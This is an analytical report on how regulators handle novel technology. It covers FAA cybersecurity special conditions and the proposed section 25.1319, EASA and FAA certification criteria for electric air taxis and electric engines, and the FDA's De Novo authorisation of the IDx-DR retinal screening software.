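The conditions are three sentences long and, like the Textron's, name no test, so most of the work is in settling on a means of compliance. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *Aviation Cybersecurity* (July 2026). According to the report, the applicant proposes a means of compliance and writes a risk assessment for each special condition. FAA engineers review the airplane's architecture and decide how to address the risks. The applicant then assembles a prototype and tests the protections under an FAA-approved plan. If the protections depend on the airline, the airline must run a network security program, which includes access controls and incident response procedures.

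The FAA first set out acceptable methods in issue papers. According to the aviation trade article *Cybersecurity Takes Step Forward* (AIN, 2025), Boeing asked for something more general, and the FAA worked on standards with Boeing, Honeywell and Collins Aerospace. About a decade ago, this work led to guidance from RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The two bodies have since updated the guidance several times, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance.

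The FAA has barely changed the wording of its cybersecurity requirements, while the standards that specify what they mean in practice have been updated. A regulator could do something similar for a faster-changing technology such as frontier AI, as long as somebody keeps the standards current.

### The cost of repetition

The FAA issued 68 cybersecurity special conditions from 2013 through 2022, an average of 6.8 a year. It estimates that one of average complexity takes about 170 hours of staff time and costs $13,498, including the work of engineers, technical writers and managers. At that rate, the conditions took about 1,160 hours a year, a little more than half of one full-time job, and cost roughly $92,000 a year.

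There were probably fewer than 68 projects, because the FAA often writes one set of conditions for access from inside the airplane and another for access from outside. On a single day in December 2018, for example, it issued one of each for the same four models of the Airbus A330 (Federal Register, 2018).

These figures cover only the FAA's side. The agency lacked information on applicants' costs and asked commenters to supply it. Those costs could easily be larger, since applicants have to negotiate the text, prepare additional data and wait for the FAA's analysis before they know the full certification basis. But nobody appears to have published a figure, and $92,000 a year is a weak reason for a federal rulemaking, so the case for a general rule has to rest mostly on consistency.

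The FAA complains that repeated one-off conditions "could result in" criteria that differ between projects and from the rules of foreign regulators, but it gave no example of two projects that it had treated differently. The published conditions vary little. The 2017 Textron conditions and the 2018 Airbus conditions on access from inside the airplane contain nearly the same requirements. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026), a short summary of conditions that took effect on June 18, 2026 for a Honeywell modification of the Dassault Falcon 900EX, lists the same requirements.

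Requirements are more likely to drift apart in the means of compliance, which the FAA settles with each applicant separately. This happened with lithium-ion batteries, when manufacturers agreed with the FAA on different methods for meeting identical conditions. The shared RTCA guidance has probably reduced this problem for cybersecurity, but until a common rule and guidance are in place, a manufacturer cannot be sure that the FAA will ask for the same thing next time.

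The part of the complaint about foreign standards is easier to confirm. If US and European standards differ, a manufacturer that wants approval in both places must meet both, or obtain special conditions, exemptions or equivalent findings to cover the differences. Europe has had a general rule since 2020, so the FAA's special conditions have differed from it, at least in form, for six years.

### From advisory committee to proposal

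The FAA decided that a single set of standards would suit the problem better, and turned to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on new rules. The committee set up a working group that included manufacturers, other US agencies and regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had been using its own special conditions.

| Date | United States | Europe |
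|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | The advisory committee accepts the task | |
| August 2016 | The working group submits its report, with unanimous recommendations | EASA has taken part in the group |
| October 2018 | Congress requires the FAA to consider revising its rules, taking the report into account | |
| February 2019 | | EASA publishes its proposal |
| July 2020 | | EASA adopts the final text |
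| August 2024 | The FAA publishes its proposal | |
| October 2024 | The comment period ends | |

The FAA's proposed section 25.1319 would require that large airplanes "be protected from intentional unauthorized electronic interactions" that could make them less safe. An applicant would have to identify and assess the security risks, mitigate them "as necessary for safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness", and prepare instructions for maintaining the protections. The Honeywell conditions list the same three aims. The working group had recommended similar text, which EASA adopted directly and the FAA rearranged to match its other regulations.

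The rule would cover only risks to the airplane's safety. For example, it would not cover a device that processes passengers' credit cards unless an attacker could use the device to reach systems that matter for flight.

The FAA says it would keep applying the same substantive requirements, but the special conditions on access from inside the airplane cover inadvertent as well as malicious changes, whereas the proposed rule covers only intentional interference. A technician with authorised access who loads the wrong file would seem to fall under the old text but not the new one. The ordinary system safety rules may cover that mistake, and the difference may not matter in practice. But the FAA did not explain it, and such details are easy to miss when an agency describes a rule as merely codifying what it already does.

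The proposal improves on the special conditions in at least one respect, because the FAA published a draft advisory circular alongside it with guidance on how to comply, and invited comments on that too. The circular refers to the guidance that applicants already use, and would let them propose another method. FAA staff would still judge whether an applicant had done enough.

The FAA did not need special conditions for engines and propellers, because it treated its existing rules for them as broad enough to cover cybersecurity and used an issue paper to describe an acceptable means of compliance. Whether it needed a special condition for this threat therefore depended partly on how the existing rules happened to be worded. The proposal would write the security requirement into the engine and propeller rules as well.

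In The Record's *FAA proposes new cybersecurity rules for airplanes*, Joseph Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, called the move beyond special conditions "long overdue" but thought the proposal did not go far enough. He wanted a process for manufacturers and operators to agree on when to update software, because attackers may find a vulnerability after the manufacturer has delivered its maintenance instructions. Saunders sells security products, but his point is a good one, since regulators certify a design at one time and the threat keeps changing afterwards. The airlines' network security programs partly address this problem, since they include incident response, and the FAA monitors how airlines carry them out.

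### Why Europe finished first

EASA published its proposal two and a half years after the working group's report and adopted the final text about sixteen months later. It helped that EASA accepted the group's wording as it stood. EASA was also responding to an EU cybersecurity requirement for all industries, which probably made the work harder to postpone.

The FAA took eight years to get from the same report to a proposal. Its notice gives the intermediate dates but no reason for the delay. The best available explanation comes from Jens Hennig, a vice-president of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association and co-chair of the working group. He told AIN that the FAA's rulemaking "had ground to a halt several years ago". The association's president, Pete Bunce, took the problem to Congress, and the FAA then began to clear its backlog. Hennig is not neutral, because he represents companies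 that wanted the rule. But his account fits the evidence that there was little disagreement about the content. The recommendations were unanimous, most manufacturers had helped to write them, and the FAA expected no significant impact on applicants.

The special conditions probably also contributed to the delay. They let every project go ahead and took up only about half of one FAA employee's time. Congress had only told the agency to consider a rule. For a rulemaking office with a long queue, a problem that already had a workable solution was easy to put off.

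The final rule was probably still pending in mid-September 2026, almost two years after comments closed. On June 1, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a blog post, reported that the FAA had not yet submitted a final rule to the White House budget office. The FAA may not have needed to, because it had classed the proposal as not "significant", and the White House normally reviews only significant rules. But GAO still described the rule as a proposal in mid-July. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on September 15, lists only one final rule, on cockpit voice recorders, though the list may be incomplete.

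### What the delay cost

If the FAA had adopted its rule in July 2020, when EASA did, it might have avoided issuing about 42 special conditions since then, saving roughly 7,000 staff hours and $570,000. This estimate assumes that special conditions continued at the rate of the previous decade. The true saving would have been smaller, because projects already under way would still have needed special conditions, and the FAA expects to need one occasionally even with the rule in place.

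Manufacturers have also had to work with two regulators whose rules take different forms, and the FAA's proposal would only partly fix that, although the FAA says it would eliminate differences from foreign standards. EASA's text also covers small airplanes and helicopters. The FAA left these out because it considers its existing rules sufficient, and the working group had mostly recommended policy changes rather than new rules for them. Hennig said that some in the helicopter industry see a gap, and that the FAA might need to amend its proposal or issue a second one.

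Hennig raised another drawback of special conditions that is harder to measure. Several federal agencies have claimed a role in transport cybersecurity, and he said that outside the FAA "a special condition is hard to explain". A general rule would make it clear that the FAA is responsible for the security of aircraft systems.

There is little sign that the delay made airplanes less safe. GAO reported no successful cyberattacks on avionics, but this is weak evidence that the protections were good, since nobody knows how many attackers have tried. A stronger argument is that the FAA applied its requirements to each new design anyway. The general rule would not have helped airplanes already in service either, because it applies when someone seeks approval for a design or a modification. For airplanes already in service, the FAA uses airworthiness directives. The National Law Review's *The Federal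 Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) reported, for instance, that in February 2026 the FAA ordered operators to fit locking features to network interfaces on certain Bombardier airplanes.

Section 21.16 does not limit how often the FAA may repeat a special condition, and no number of repetitions obliges it to write a general rule. The agency tends to deal with the accumulated work in batches. It did so for small jets in an earlier proposal, *Certification of Turbojets*, which it justified by the workload of processing exemptions, special conditions and equivalent-safety findings. It is now trying the same on a larger scale for large airplanes. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposal of June 26, 2026 that would turn frequently issued special conditions and exemptions into general rules, including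 those for executive cabins, emergency exit lighting and fire protection in lavatories. The FAA later extended the comment period by a month, to September 24.

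## Electric air taxis in Europe and the United States

An electric air taxi takes off vertically on several battery-powered rotors or propellers and carries a few passengers a short distance, usually in or around a city. Many designs use wings for forward flight. Neither the airplane rules nor the helicopter rules fit these aircraft well. The airplane rules are written for aircraft that take off and land on runways and can glide if the engine stops. The helicopter rules are written for aircraft whose rotor keeps turning during a descent without power, which lets the pilot land (autorotation). Some air taxis can neither glide nor autorotate.

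EASA and the FAA received applications for electric air taxis at about the same time. EASA wrote one special condition for the whole class. The FAA argued internally for a long time about which part of its regulations to use, and ended up writing criteria for one manufacturer at a time.

| Date | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | EASA receives several requests to certify air taxis | |
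| October 2018 | EASA publishes its proposed special condition | |
| November 2018 | The comment period ends | Joby applies for a type certificate |
| July 2019 | EASA issues the condition and its answers to comments | |
| September 2021 | | The FAA issues special conditions for magniX's electric engines |
| April 2022 | | The FAA settles on a legal route for winged air taxis |
| November 2022 | | The FAA proposes criteria for Joby's aircraft |
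| March 2024 | | The FAA publishes the final criteria for Joby |
| June 2024 | EASA issues a revised condition | |
| July 2025 | EASA proposes a fifth set of means of compliance | |

### One condition for a whole class

According to Tauszig's *Special Condition VTOL* (2024), a conference paper by an EASA staff member, the agency decided that its existing standards could not deal with this kind of vertical take-off and landing (VTOL) aircraft. It instead drafted a complete set of requirements, called a special condition, by starting from its standards for small airplanes and adding elements from those for small helicopters.

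This went beyond the usual use of a special condition. The FAA's conditions on cabin glass and batteries each added a few requirements to an otherwise complete rulebook, whereas the European text covers flight performance, structures, propulsion, electrical systems and the cockpit. France's civil aviation authority objected that special conditions were meant for departures from the requirements for an existing type of aircraft, and that no requirements existed for this type. EASA replied in its *SC-VTOL-01 Comment Response Document* that it was issuing the text for actual certification projects and that ordinary rulemaking would continue in parallel.

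Because EASA tied its rules to actual projects, it also left out pressurised cabins and aerobatics, which no applicant had proposed. The FAA and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association asked EASA to add rules on pressurisation, which they considered well understood. EASA refused, but said it might add them if the need arose.

EASA then had to define which aircraft belonged to the class. The proposal described aircraft with "lift/thrust units used to generate powered lift and control", which also fits helicopters. Airbus, Sikorsky and the French authority worried that manufacturers of ordinary small helicopters would use the new text to avoid stricter rules. EASA added a requirement that the aircraft use more than two such units for vertical take-off or landing. Tauszig wrote that the agency had also considered a test based on how much lift comes from fixed wings, but decided that a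 fair threshold would be extremely difficult to set because ducts, tails and parts of the airframe can produce lift too.

### How safe an air taxi has to be

The text has two categories. After a critical failure, an aircraft in Category Enhanced must be able to fly on to its destination or to a landing site the operator chose in advance. EASA requires this category for aircraft that will carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas such as cities. An aircraft in Category Basic only has to be able to make a controlled emergency landing, comparable to a glide or an autorotation.

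For Category Enhanced, a catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, the same limit that EASA applies to the strictest category of small helicopters. For Category Basic, the limit is once in 10 million hours with no passengers or one, once in 100 million with two to six, and once in a billion with seven to nine. Each of these limits is ten times stricter than the one for a small airplane with the same number of seats. Tauszig justified the difference by saying that air taxis, unlike the small airplanes of the past, have advanced flight controls and use the same rotors for lift and steering.

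EASA checked these targets against other ways of travelling. It simulated air taxi flights and counted deaths per billion passenger-kilometres:

| Mode of transport | Deaths per billion passenger-kilometres |
|---|---|
| Air taxi within a city, one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours | 83 |
| Motorcycle and other powered two-wheelers | 37 |
| Air taxi within a city, one in 100 million hours | 8.3 |
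| Car | 2.7 |
| Air taxi within a city, one in a billion hours | 0.83 |
| Bus or coach | 0.23 |
| Airline | 0.06 |

EASA concluded that one in a billion was the lowest acceptable target for commercial passenger flights. The table makes air taxis look safer than they would be, because their figures count only random system failures while the others count every cause of death. Tauszig noted that operational causes are thought to make conventional aircraft about ten times less safe than system failures alone would. If the same were true of air taxis, the best figure in the table would rise to about 8, roughly three times the rate for cars.

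EASA had also commissioned a survey of 4,000 European residents, and the resulting study recommended that air taxis be as safe as current aviation. EASA's target falls short of airline safety by the agency's own numbers. Tauszig conceded that a stricter target would be desirable, but wrote that analyses become difficult at smaller probabilities. So the agency based its requirement partly on what the public wanted and partly on what engineers could show. A regulator without a conventional product to compare with will probably have to make a similar compromise.

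### What the comments changed

EASA took comments on the proposal until November 15, 2018, allowing about a month when the required minimum was three weeks. Airbus said it was "very surprised" by the process and the short timeframe. Airbus and France both asked for a second consultation on the revised text, but EASA did not hold one. It had received more than 1,000 comments, and in July 2019 it published the final text with a 227-page document responding to them.

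For each comment, EASA's document gives the commenter's name, the change requested, the agency's verdict (accepted, partially accepted, noted or not accepted) and a reply. Explanatory notes cover points that many people raised. The FAA summarises comments by topic and often attributes them only to "one commenter". The European format makes it much easier to see who asked for what and where EASA avoided the question.

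The weight limit is the clearest case of a comment changing the text. The proposal covered aircraft of up to 2,000 kg with up to five passengers. EASA received 31 comments on these limits, and most of the commenters either objected to them or asked where they came from. Arrival Jet, a company developing an electric aircraft, calculated that a 30-mile trip would need a battery of 100 to 300 kWh. It estimated that, with current technology, the complete battery would weigh 560 to 1,020 kg, including 400 to 800 kg for the cells. The company argued that a 2,000 kg aircraft was not feasible once the airframe, motors and passengers were added, and asked for a limit of 4,000 kg.

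Rolls-Royce, Sikorsky and Vertical Aerospace asked EASA to set the weight limit at 3,175 kg, the European limit for small helicopters, and EASA agreed. It also raised the passenger limit to nine. Embraer and Lilium wanted the small-airplane limit of 8,618 kg. EASA refused because, above the small-helicopter limits, it would have had to consider all its requirements for large helicopters too. Joby's aircraft, at 4,800 pounds (about 2,180 kg), would have been too heavy under EASA's first proposal.

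In June 2024 EASA raised the limit again, to 5,700 kg, partly so that applicants could install bigger batteries. Arrival Jet had been right about the problem, and the earlier increase to 3,175 kg had only postponed it.

A second group of commenters persuaded EASA to delete a paragraph stating that the condition could apply to remotely piloted aircraft and to aircraft "with various degrees of autonomy". Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil, France and the United Kingdom pointed out that the proposal contained too little to support this. For instance, it had no requirements for the radio link to a remote pilot. An FAA commenter asked whether EASA had any means of compliance for such aircraft and, if not, whether it really wanted "to codify a requirement like this". France added that all serious developers had announced that their first versions would have a pilot. EASA said that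 it would add objectives for remote piloting and autonomy later.

The agency kept the link between an aircraft's design approval and its use. Volocopter, a German developer, filed a "substantive objection" to the sentence that requires Category Enhanced for city flights and paying passengers. It argued that a type certificate should describe the aircraft, and that operating rules should determine what people may do with it. If EASA put an operating limit into the certification basis, changing that limit later would mean amending the certification basis, the type certificate, the foreign approvals based on that certificate, the operating regulation and the operator's approval. Otherwise only the last two would need to change. Daimler, the European airports' association and several others made similar points.

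EASA rejected all of these comments. It replied that such links already existed, for example when it certifies an aircraft for flight by instruments or only in good visibility, and that the link let it apply the highest safety level where people on the ground were at risk. It said foreign regulators could drop the limit, because they usually reissue the flight manual and the data sheet that contain it. It added that the certification basis only records the assumptions at the time of approval, and that a new operating rule would not necessarily require an update.

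This last point is weaker than the others. If the operating rules became stricter, the old certification basis would indeed do no harm, but if they became looser, an aircraft certified as Basic would still have the old limit in its flight manual until somebody amended it. Airbus, however, supported EASA and wanted the sentence kept to limit the use of the condition.

The FAA was among the most persistent commenters. It warned that the European text would "dramatically de-harmonize our regulatory requirements" and urged EASA to agree on a common approach with the FAA before publishing. In reply to at least six of the FAA's comments, EASA said that it had tried to engage the FAA at several levels six months before issuing the text, and had gone ahead because its certification projects could not wait.

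### Objectives first, methods later

Sikorsky, a helicopter manufacturer, objected to the whole design of the European text. It wrote that the condition "creates no actionable basis for certification" because EASA still had to develop the means of compliance. It proposed that EASA certify these aircraft under existing rules, with individual special conditions, until standard methods were available. EASA did not accept the proposal and replied that it would develop methods specifically for the new condition.

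Sikorsky had described the text accurately. EASA followed the format of its revised standards for small airplanes, which state objectives and leave the details to the means of compliance. For example, the section on climbing requires an aircraft to meet "minimum climb performance" without giving a figure. Boeing counted 19 uses of "critical" and 39 of "likely", neither of them defined, and EASA agreed to clarify both terms.

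EASA took this approach because the designs varied. Some air taxis have wings and some do not, some have dozens of motors, and one proposal uses hydraulic power instead of electric motors. Tauszig wrote that EASA wanted a level playing field between all of them for similar types of operation. France objected that an aircraft that can almost glide after losing power cannot have the same safety requirements as one that drops straight down. EASA responded by applying the same objectives to every design and letting the means of compliance differ.

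An example from Tauszig's paper shows how much depends on the means of compliance. For a helicopter, the regulator has long known that the failure to plan for is the loss of an engine. An air taxi might lose more performance from a failed battery or a motor stuck at one speed. EASA therefore requires the applicant to find the worst failure, or combination of failures, that is not "extremely improbable". For Category Enhanced, that term means less than once in a billion flight hours.

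Suppose an aircraft flies 15 nautical miles in 15 minutes and has eight independent batteries, each of which fails about once in 10,000 hours. The applicant must plan for two batteries failing together, but three failing together is unlikely enough to ignore. The applicant then calculates how far the aircraft could still fly after losing two, which is 4 nautical miles if they fail in the first five minutes, 3 in the next five, and 2 in the last five. The operator must choose a route that always keeps a suitable landing site within that range. These requirements cannot be derived from the phrase "continued safe flight and landing" in the condition.

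The methods for lithium-ion batteries also differ from what the FAA accepted for the original Boeing 787. Like Boeing's redesign, they assume that a battery will sometimes fail. EASA requires an enclosure that contains a propulsion battery fire so that the aircraft can still land safely. It does not require a means of extinguishing the fire, because it considers that impractical. The enclosure may vent gases overboard, and the manufacturer must publish the area around the aircraft that these gases would make dangerous. The manufacturer must also test the battery by dropping it from 15 metres onto a hard surface.

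For Category Enhanced, EASA also requires manufacturers to monitor important parts in service to check whether they fail as rarely as the safety assessment assumed. If a manufacturer underestimated a failure rate, as Boeing did for the 787's battery cells, monitoring would reveal the error only once aircraft were flying, but it would give the regulator a routine way to learn of it.

EASA published the methods in stages, starting with those that would affect designs the most. By May 2021 it had published a second version of the first set. The public could comment on provisions in the second set from June to September 2021, and EASA had published a third version of that set by December 2022. A third set followed. According to EASA's *Special Condition for VTOL and Means of Compliance*, comments on the fourth set closed in March 2024, and the agency published the final version on July 11, 2025.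 A week later it proposed a fifth set, with new methods and corrections to earlier ones. EUROCAE, the European standards body that also worked on aircraft cybersecurity, had meanwhile set up a group for air taxis. By mid-2024 the group had published 16 technical standards and was preparing 14 more.

The fourth set alone took almost 19 months from the start of its consultation, twice as long as the special condition. Sikorsky was therefore right that the special condition came long before the methods for complying with it, and manufacturers had to make design decisions in the meantime. But the public could see and criticise the methods, although Canada's regulator had predicted in 2018 that EASA would develop them without public consultation.

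### The United Kingdom's copy

The United Kingdom took over the first issue of the condition, along with other European technical standards, when it left the EU. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, proposed a second issue in its *Consultation Paper Special Condition UK.SC.VTOL* (2025). The CAA allowed 25 days for comments, although its procedures required only two weeks.

The proposal followed EASA's revision of June 2024, which raised the weight limit and added a requirement on electrical wiring, because these aircraft carry unusually high electrical power. The revision also added categories for flights over water and for operating from floating surfaces. EASA reworded two other provisions after discussions with the FAA.

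The CAA departed from EASA only in its wording on which aircraft the condition covers. In 2024 the EU had redefined a rotorcraft as an aircraft that depends on no more than two rotors, which made it easier to treat air taxis as a separate category. The United Kingdom had not changed its definition, so the CAA kept the older wording. The difference may never affect a real aircraft, but it shows that a regulator cannot copy a special condition unchanged if the surrounding law is different. The British draft also still required applicants to use means of compliance "accepted by EASA", presumably an oversight, since the CAA would approve the aircraft.

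The CAA also had a procedural reason to act. European and British rules require the regulator to set the applicable standards again if a project takes longer than the time allowed. A company that applied under the first issue could therefore have to meet the second.

### The FAA's long choice of route

Winged air taxis belong to a category the FAA calls powered-lift, for aircraft that take off vertically on engine power and cruise mainly on fixed wings. In June 2023, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, reported that the agency had never written airworthiness standards and operating rules for powered-lift, although it had defined the category more than two decades earlier.

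This left two possible routes, which GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026) describes. The FAA could apply existing standards and add special conditions for whatever was new, or it could treat the aircraft as a "special class" under section 21.17(b) of its regulations. For a special class, the agency selects whichever parts of its standards for airplanes, helicopters, balloons, engines and propellers suit the design, then fills the gaps with criteria that provide an equivalent level of safety.

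The auditors found that for more than four years the FAA made little progress in choosing between certification paths. They described "significant internal debates and a lack of consensus", and blamed regulatory, management and communication problems. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the FAA resolved the dispute in April 2022 by changing course. The agency now treats winged air taxis as special-class aircraft.

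By that time Joby's application was almost three and a half years old, and EASA had published its condition nearly three years earlier. The criticism seems fair. The FAA had good reason to take time over technical requirements for a new kind of aircraft, but its staff did not need flight-test data to decide which section of the regulations to use. The delay also left applicants unsure which list of requirements they were designing for. The auditors expected further difficulties as certification went on.

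### Joby's criteria

Joby's JAS4-1 carries a pilot and four passengers. It has six tilting electric engines, each with a five-bladed propeller, on a conventional wing. The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2024) gives the history. Joby applied on November 2, 2018. Applications last three years, and when Joby's ran out, the FAA extended it on the condition that Joby meet the standards in force on June 14, 2022. The FAA published its proposal on November 8, 2022, extended the comment period to December 22, and published the final criteria on March 8, 2024.

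The FAA received responses from 46 commenters, including Joby's competitors, such as Archer, Beta, Lilium and Volocopter, and regulators from Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Japan and China. The document binds only Joby, but the competitors presumably expected the FAA to reuse much of the text for them.

The FAA changed its proposed criteria considerably in response to these comments. The main dispute was over the safety target. The FAA had proposed a single minimum, and EASA, Airbus, the pilots' union ALPA and several others asked for a higher one. The final criteria have two levels. Under "essential performance", the aircraft must be able to keep flying and land safely after a critical failure, but not necessarily at the planned site or an alternate. Under "increased performance", it must be able to reach one of those sites after any failure that Joby has not shown to be extremely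 improbable. The aircraft must meet at least one level, and the FAA may approve it for both, with different operating limits.

Commenters also asked what "loss of thrust" meant. The FAA had taken the phrase from older standards based on the assumption that a failed engine simply stops. On the JAS4-1, computers control the flight path partly by adjusting the propellers, so a fault might produce too much thrust. A tilting engine might also get stuck in the wrong position. The FAA agreed that the old phrase was inadequate and defined a "critical change of thrust", which covers both the amount of thrust and its direction.

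The agency dropped a proposed requirement for a device to deter birds, along with requirements on aerobatics and water operations that did not apply to the aircraft. It also clarified that the criteria could apply to later Joby models on the same certificate. Otherwise, each modification might have required a new application.

A commenter asked the FAA to protect people on the ground as well as those on board, since air taxis would fly over crowded cities. The FAA's reply was less convincing than its other answers. It said that protecting the occupants from serious injury in an emergency landing "inherently provides a level of protection" for people below. This is not obviously true, because an aircraft could land gently enough for its passengers and still hit a pedestrian. EASA addresses the risk more directly by counting deaths on the ground, and for Category Enhanced it classifies a failure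 that causes even one death as catastrophic.

Several commenters suggested that the FAA adopt the European condition. The FAA declined, although it acknowledged that its two levels resembled EASA's two categories. It said that it was approving a design and decides on operations separately. Volocopter had urged EASA to follow the same principle in 2018. As a result, an aircraft must be in Category Enhanced to carry paying passengers in Europe, whereas the US design criteria impose no such requirement. The FAA may still set limits through its operating approvals.

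The methods are also less visible than in Europe. The FAA had not accepted any industry standards for powered-lift aircraft, so it has been settling Joby's means of compliance through issue papers, which outsiders normally do not see.

### Electric engines

An aircraft manufacturer can have its engines approved as part of the aircraft, and Joby's criteria include requirements for the JAS4-1's engines. A company that sells engines to others needs a separate approval. Warwick reports in *FAA Issues Special Conditions For Electric Engine Certification* that magniX, based in Washington State, was the first to apply to the FAA for approval of an electric propulsion unit.

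The FAA did have standards for engines, so it used the same kind of special condition as for the 787. It found that an electric motor and its controller were novel compared with the technology its engine standards were written for. It published a proposal in November 2020 and the final conditions, which fill 27 pages of the Federal Register, in September 2021. The proposal covered the magni250 and magni500 models, and the final conditions covered the magni350 and magni650.

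Niles reports in *FAA Sets Special Rules For magniX Electric Motors* that the conditions cover 32 factors, including high-voltage cables, durability and power output. The FAA stressed that they applied only to the two magniX models and were not a general rule.

In practice, the magniX conditions became a model for other companies. In December 2024 the FAA issued separate conditions for a BETA Technologies engine. For a Safran engine the same month, the FAA (2024) drew on the magniX conditions, a 2018 industry standard for electric propulsion, and information about the engine itself. The FAA (2026) named the same conditions and standard in a March 2026 notice about a ZeroAvia engine. Reusing these documents gives some consistency, but each company still needs its own text, notice and review. EASA again has a single text, special condition E-19, for all electric and hybrid engines.

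### What each route cost

GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the FAA had not issued a type certificate for any electric aircraft that carries people, including airplanes that use a runway. EASA does not appear to have certified an air taxi under its special condition either. Both agencies have spent years on rules for air taxis, but without certified aircraft, nobody yet knows how well the rules work in service.

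EASA produced its text much faster than the FAA. It took nine months from proposal to final condition, while the FAA took sixteen months for Joby's criteria, or more than five years counting from Joby's application. EASA's condition was published more than four and a half years before the FAA's criteria. As far as the record shows, though, this lead has not yet led to an air taxi in service. Manufacturers still had to design and test their aircraft, and many of the detailed methods came years after the objectives. It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the regulators. MagniX was aiming for approval in 2023, and GAO found that the FAA was still evaluating electric engines case by case in 2026.

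Another drawback of creating a new class was that the operating rules for airplanes and helicopters did not cover it. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association warned EASA in 2018 that a separate category would condemn the industry to "decades of special approvals and one-off agreements". It wanted EASA to classify each aircraft as an airplane or a helicopter so that operators could start under existing rules. EASA refused and said work on new operating rules had begun. The EU adopted them in 2024.

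Under Europe's single text, manufacturers face more consistent requirements. A company can read the rules its competitors must meet and comment on both the objectives and the methods. But the text has changed once, and the United Kingdom may apply a slightly different version. In the United States, the FAA keeps its criteria consistent mainly by borrowing from earlier documents. GAO interviewed 30 companies and other organisations, which it did not claim were representative, and heard that the process lacked standardisation and that the FAA had too few staff with expertise in electric propulsion. In an earlier review, GAO had heard a similar worry, that the case-by-case approach might take too much time if manufacturers submitted many different designs.

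A manufacturer that wants to sell in both Europe and the United States has to deal with both regulatory systems. The FAA warned in 2018 that this would cause "significant challenges, confusion, and undue burden". The two systems have since moved closer, mainly because the FAA added a second performance level after EASA and others asked for a higher target, and because EASA reworded some provisions in 2024. The regulators still disagree about whether a design approval should determine if an aircraft may carry paying passengers.

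Both agencies would like to replace these instruments with general rules. As of March 2026, the FAA was considering dedicated standards for electric vertical take-off aircraft. EASA said in 2018 that it would turn its special condition into a permanent standard once it had more experience with the aircraft, but in July 2025 it was still taking comments on how to comply with the special condition.

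## Medical AI devices: the FDA's special controls and pre-approved changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new kind of medical device and set the rule for later devices of that kind in a single order. In April 2018 it did this for IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. More recently, the FDA has begun to approve some software changes before the manufacturer makes them. This matters for AI because developers may want to retrain a product many times after its approval.

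### How a new device gets its own class

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices only have to meet general controls, the basic requirements for all devices. One example is the Haidinger brush, an instrument that shows a patient two brush-like images to test visual function. Class II devices must also meet special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

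Any device that was not on the market before May 28, 1976 starts in class III by default. A manufacturer can usually avoid premarket approval by showing, in a submission called a 510(k), that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. A device without a predicate cannot use this route, so even a low-risk invention could face the heaviest regulation simply because it was new.

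Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 to deal with this problem. At first a manufacturer had to file a 510(k), wait for the FDA to place the device in class III, and then ask for a new classification. A later statute let manufacturers with no predicate apply directly, as IDx did for IDx-DR. The FDA must decide by written order within 120 days. It can put the device in class II if it has enough information to write special controls that give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The device then becomes a predicate, and competitors can use the 510(k) route if they meet the same controls. The FDA describes this procedure in *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order on heart-imaging software.

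Unlike the FAA when it sets special conditions, the FDA weighs a device's probable benefits against its probable risks, so it can assess a product that has no conventional counterpart. But it can only do this for a stated use. It can estimate the benefit of finding eye disease early and the harm of missing it, whereas a use described only as "analysing images" would be too vague to assess.

### The IDx-DR trial

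IDx submitted its application, DEN180001, on January 12, 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later, on April 11. According to the University of Iowa (2018), where the underlying research took place, the FDA had designated IDx-DR a "Breakthrough Device", which entitled the company to an expedited review.

Staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye with a specific camera, the Topcon NW400, and send them to a server. If the photographs are good enough, the software either reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy, in which case the patient should see an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and recommends another screening in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* described the software as the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

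According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on the software firm Innolitics' page *IDx-DR*, IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the study, the company recruited people with high blood sugar so that more participants would have serious disease.

The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received one four-hour training session. After they had a result, a professional photographer took a more extensive set of images with a different camera. Three expert readers at an independent reading centre graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's result. The company then compared the software's answer for each patient with the readers' grade.

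Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. IDx and the FDA had set minimum values for both before the results came in. The positive and negative predictive values are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Minimum set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
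| Sensitivity | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9 to 92.9% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9 to 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 72.7% (173 of 238) | | None |
| Negative predictive value | 95.7% (556 of 581) | | None |

The specificity result is solid, since even the low end of its interval is above the minimum. The observed sensitivity also passed, but its interval extends about three points below the minimum, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 85%.

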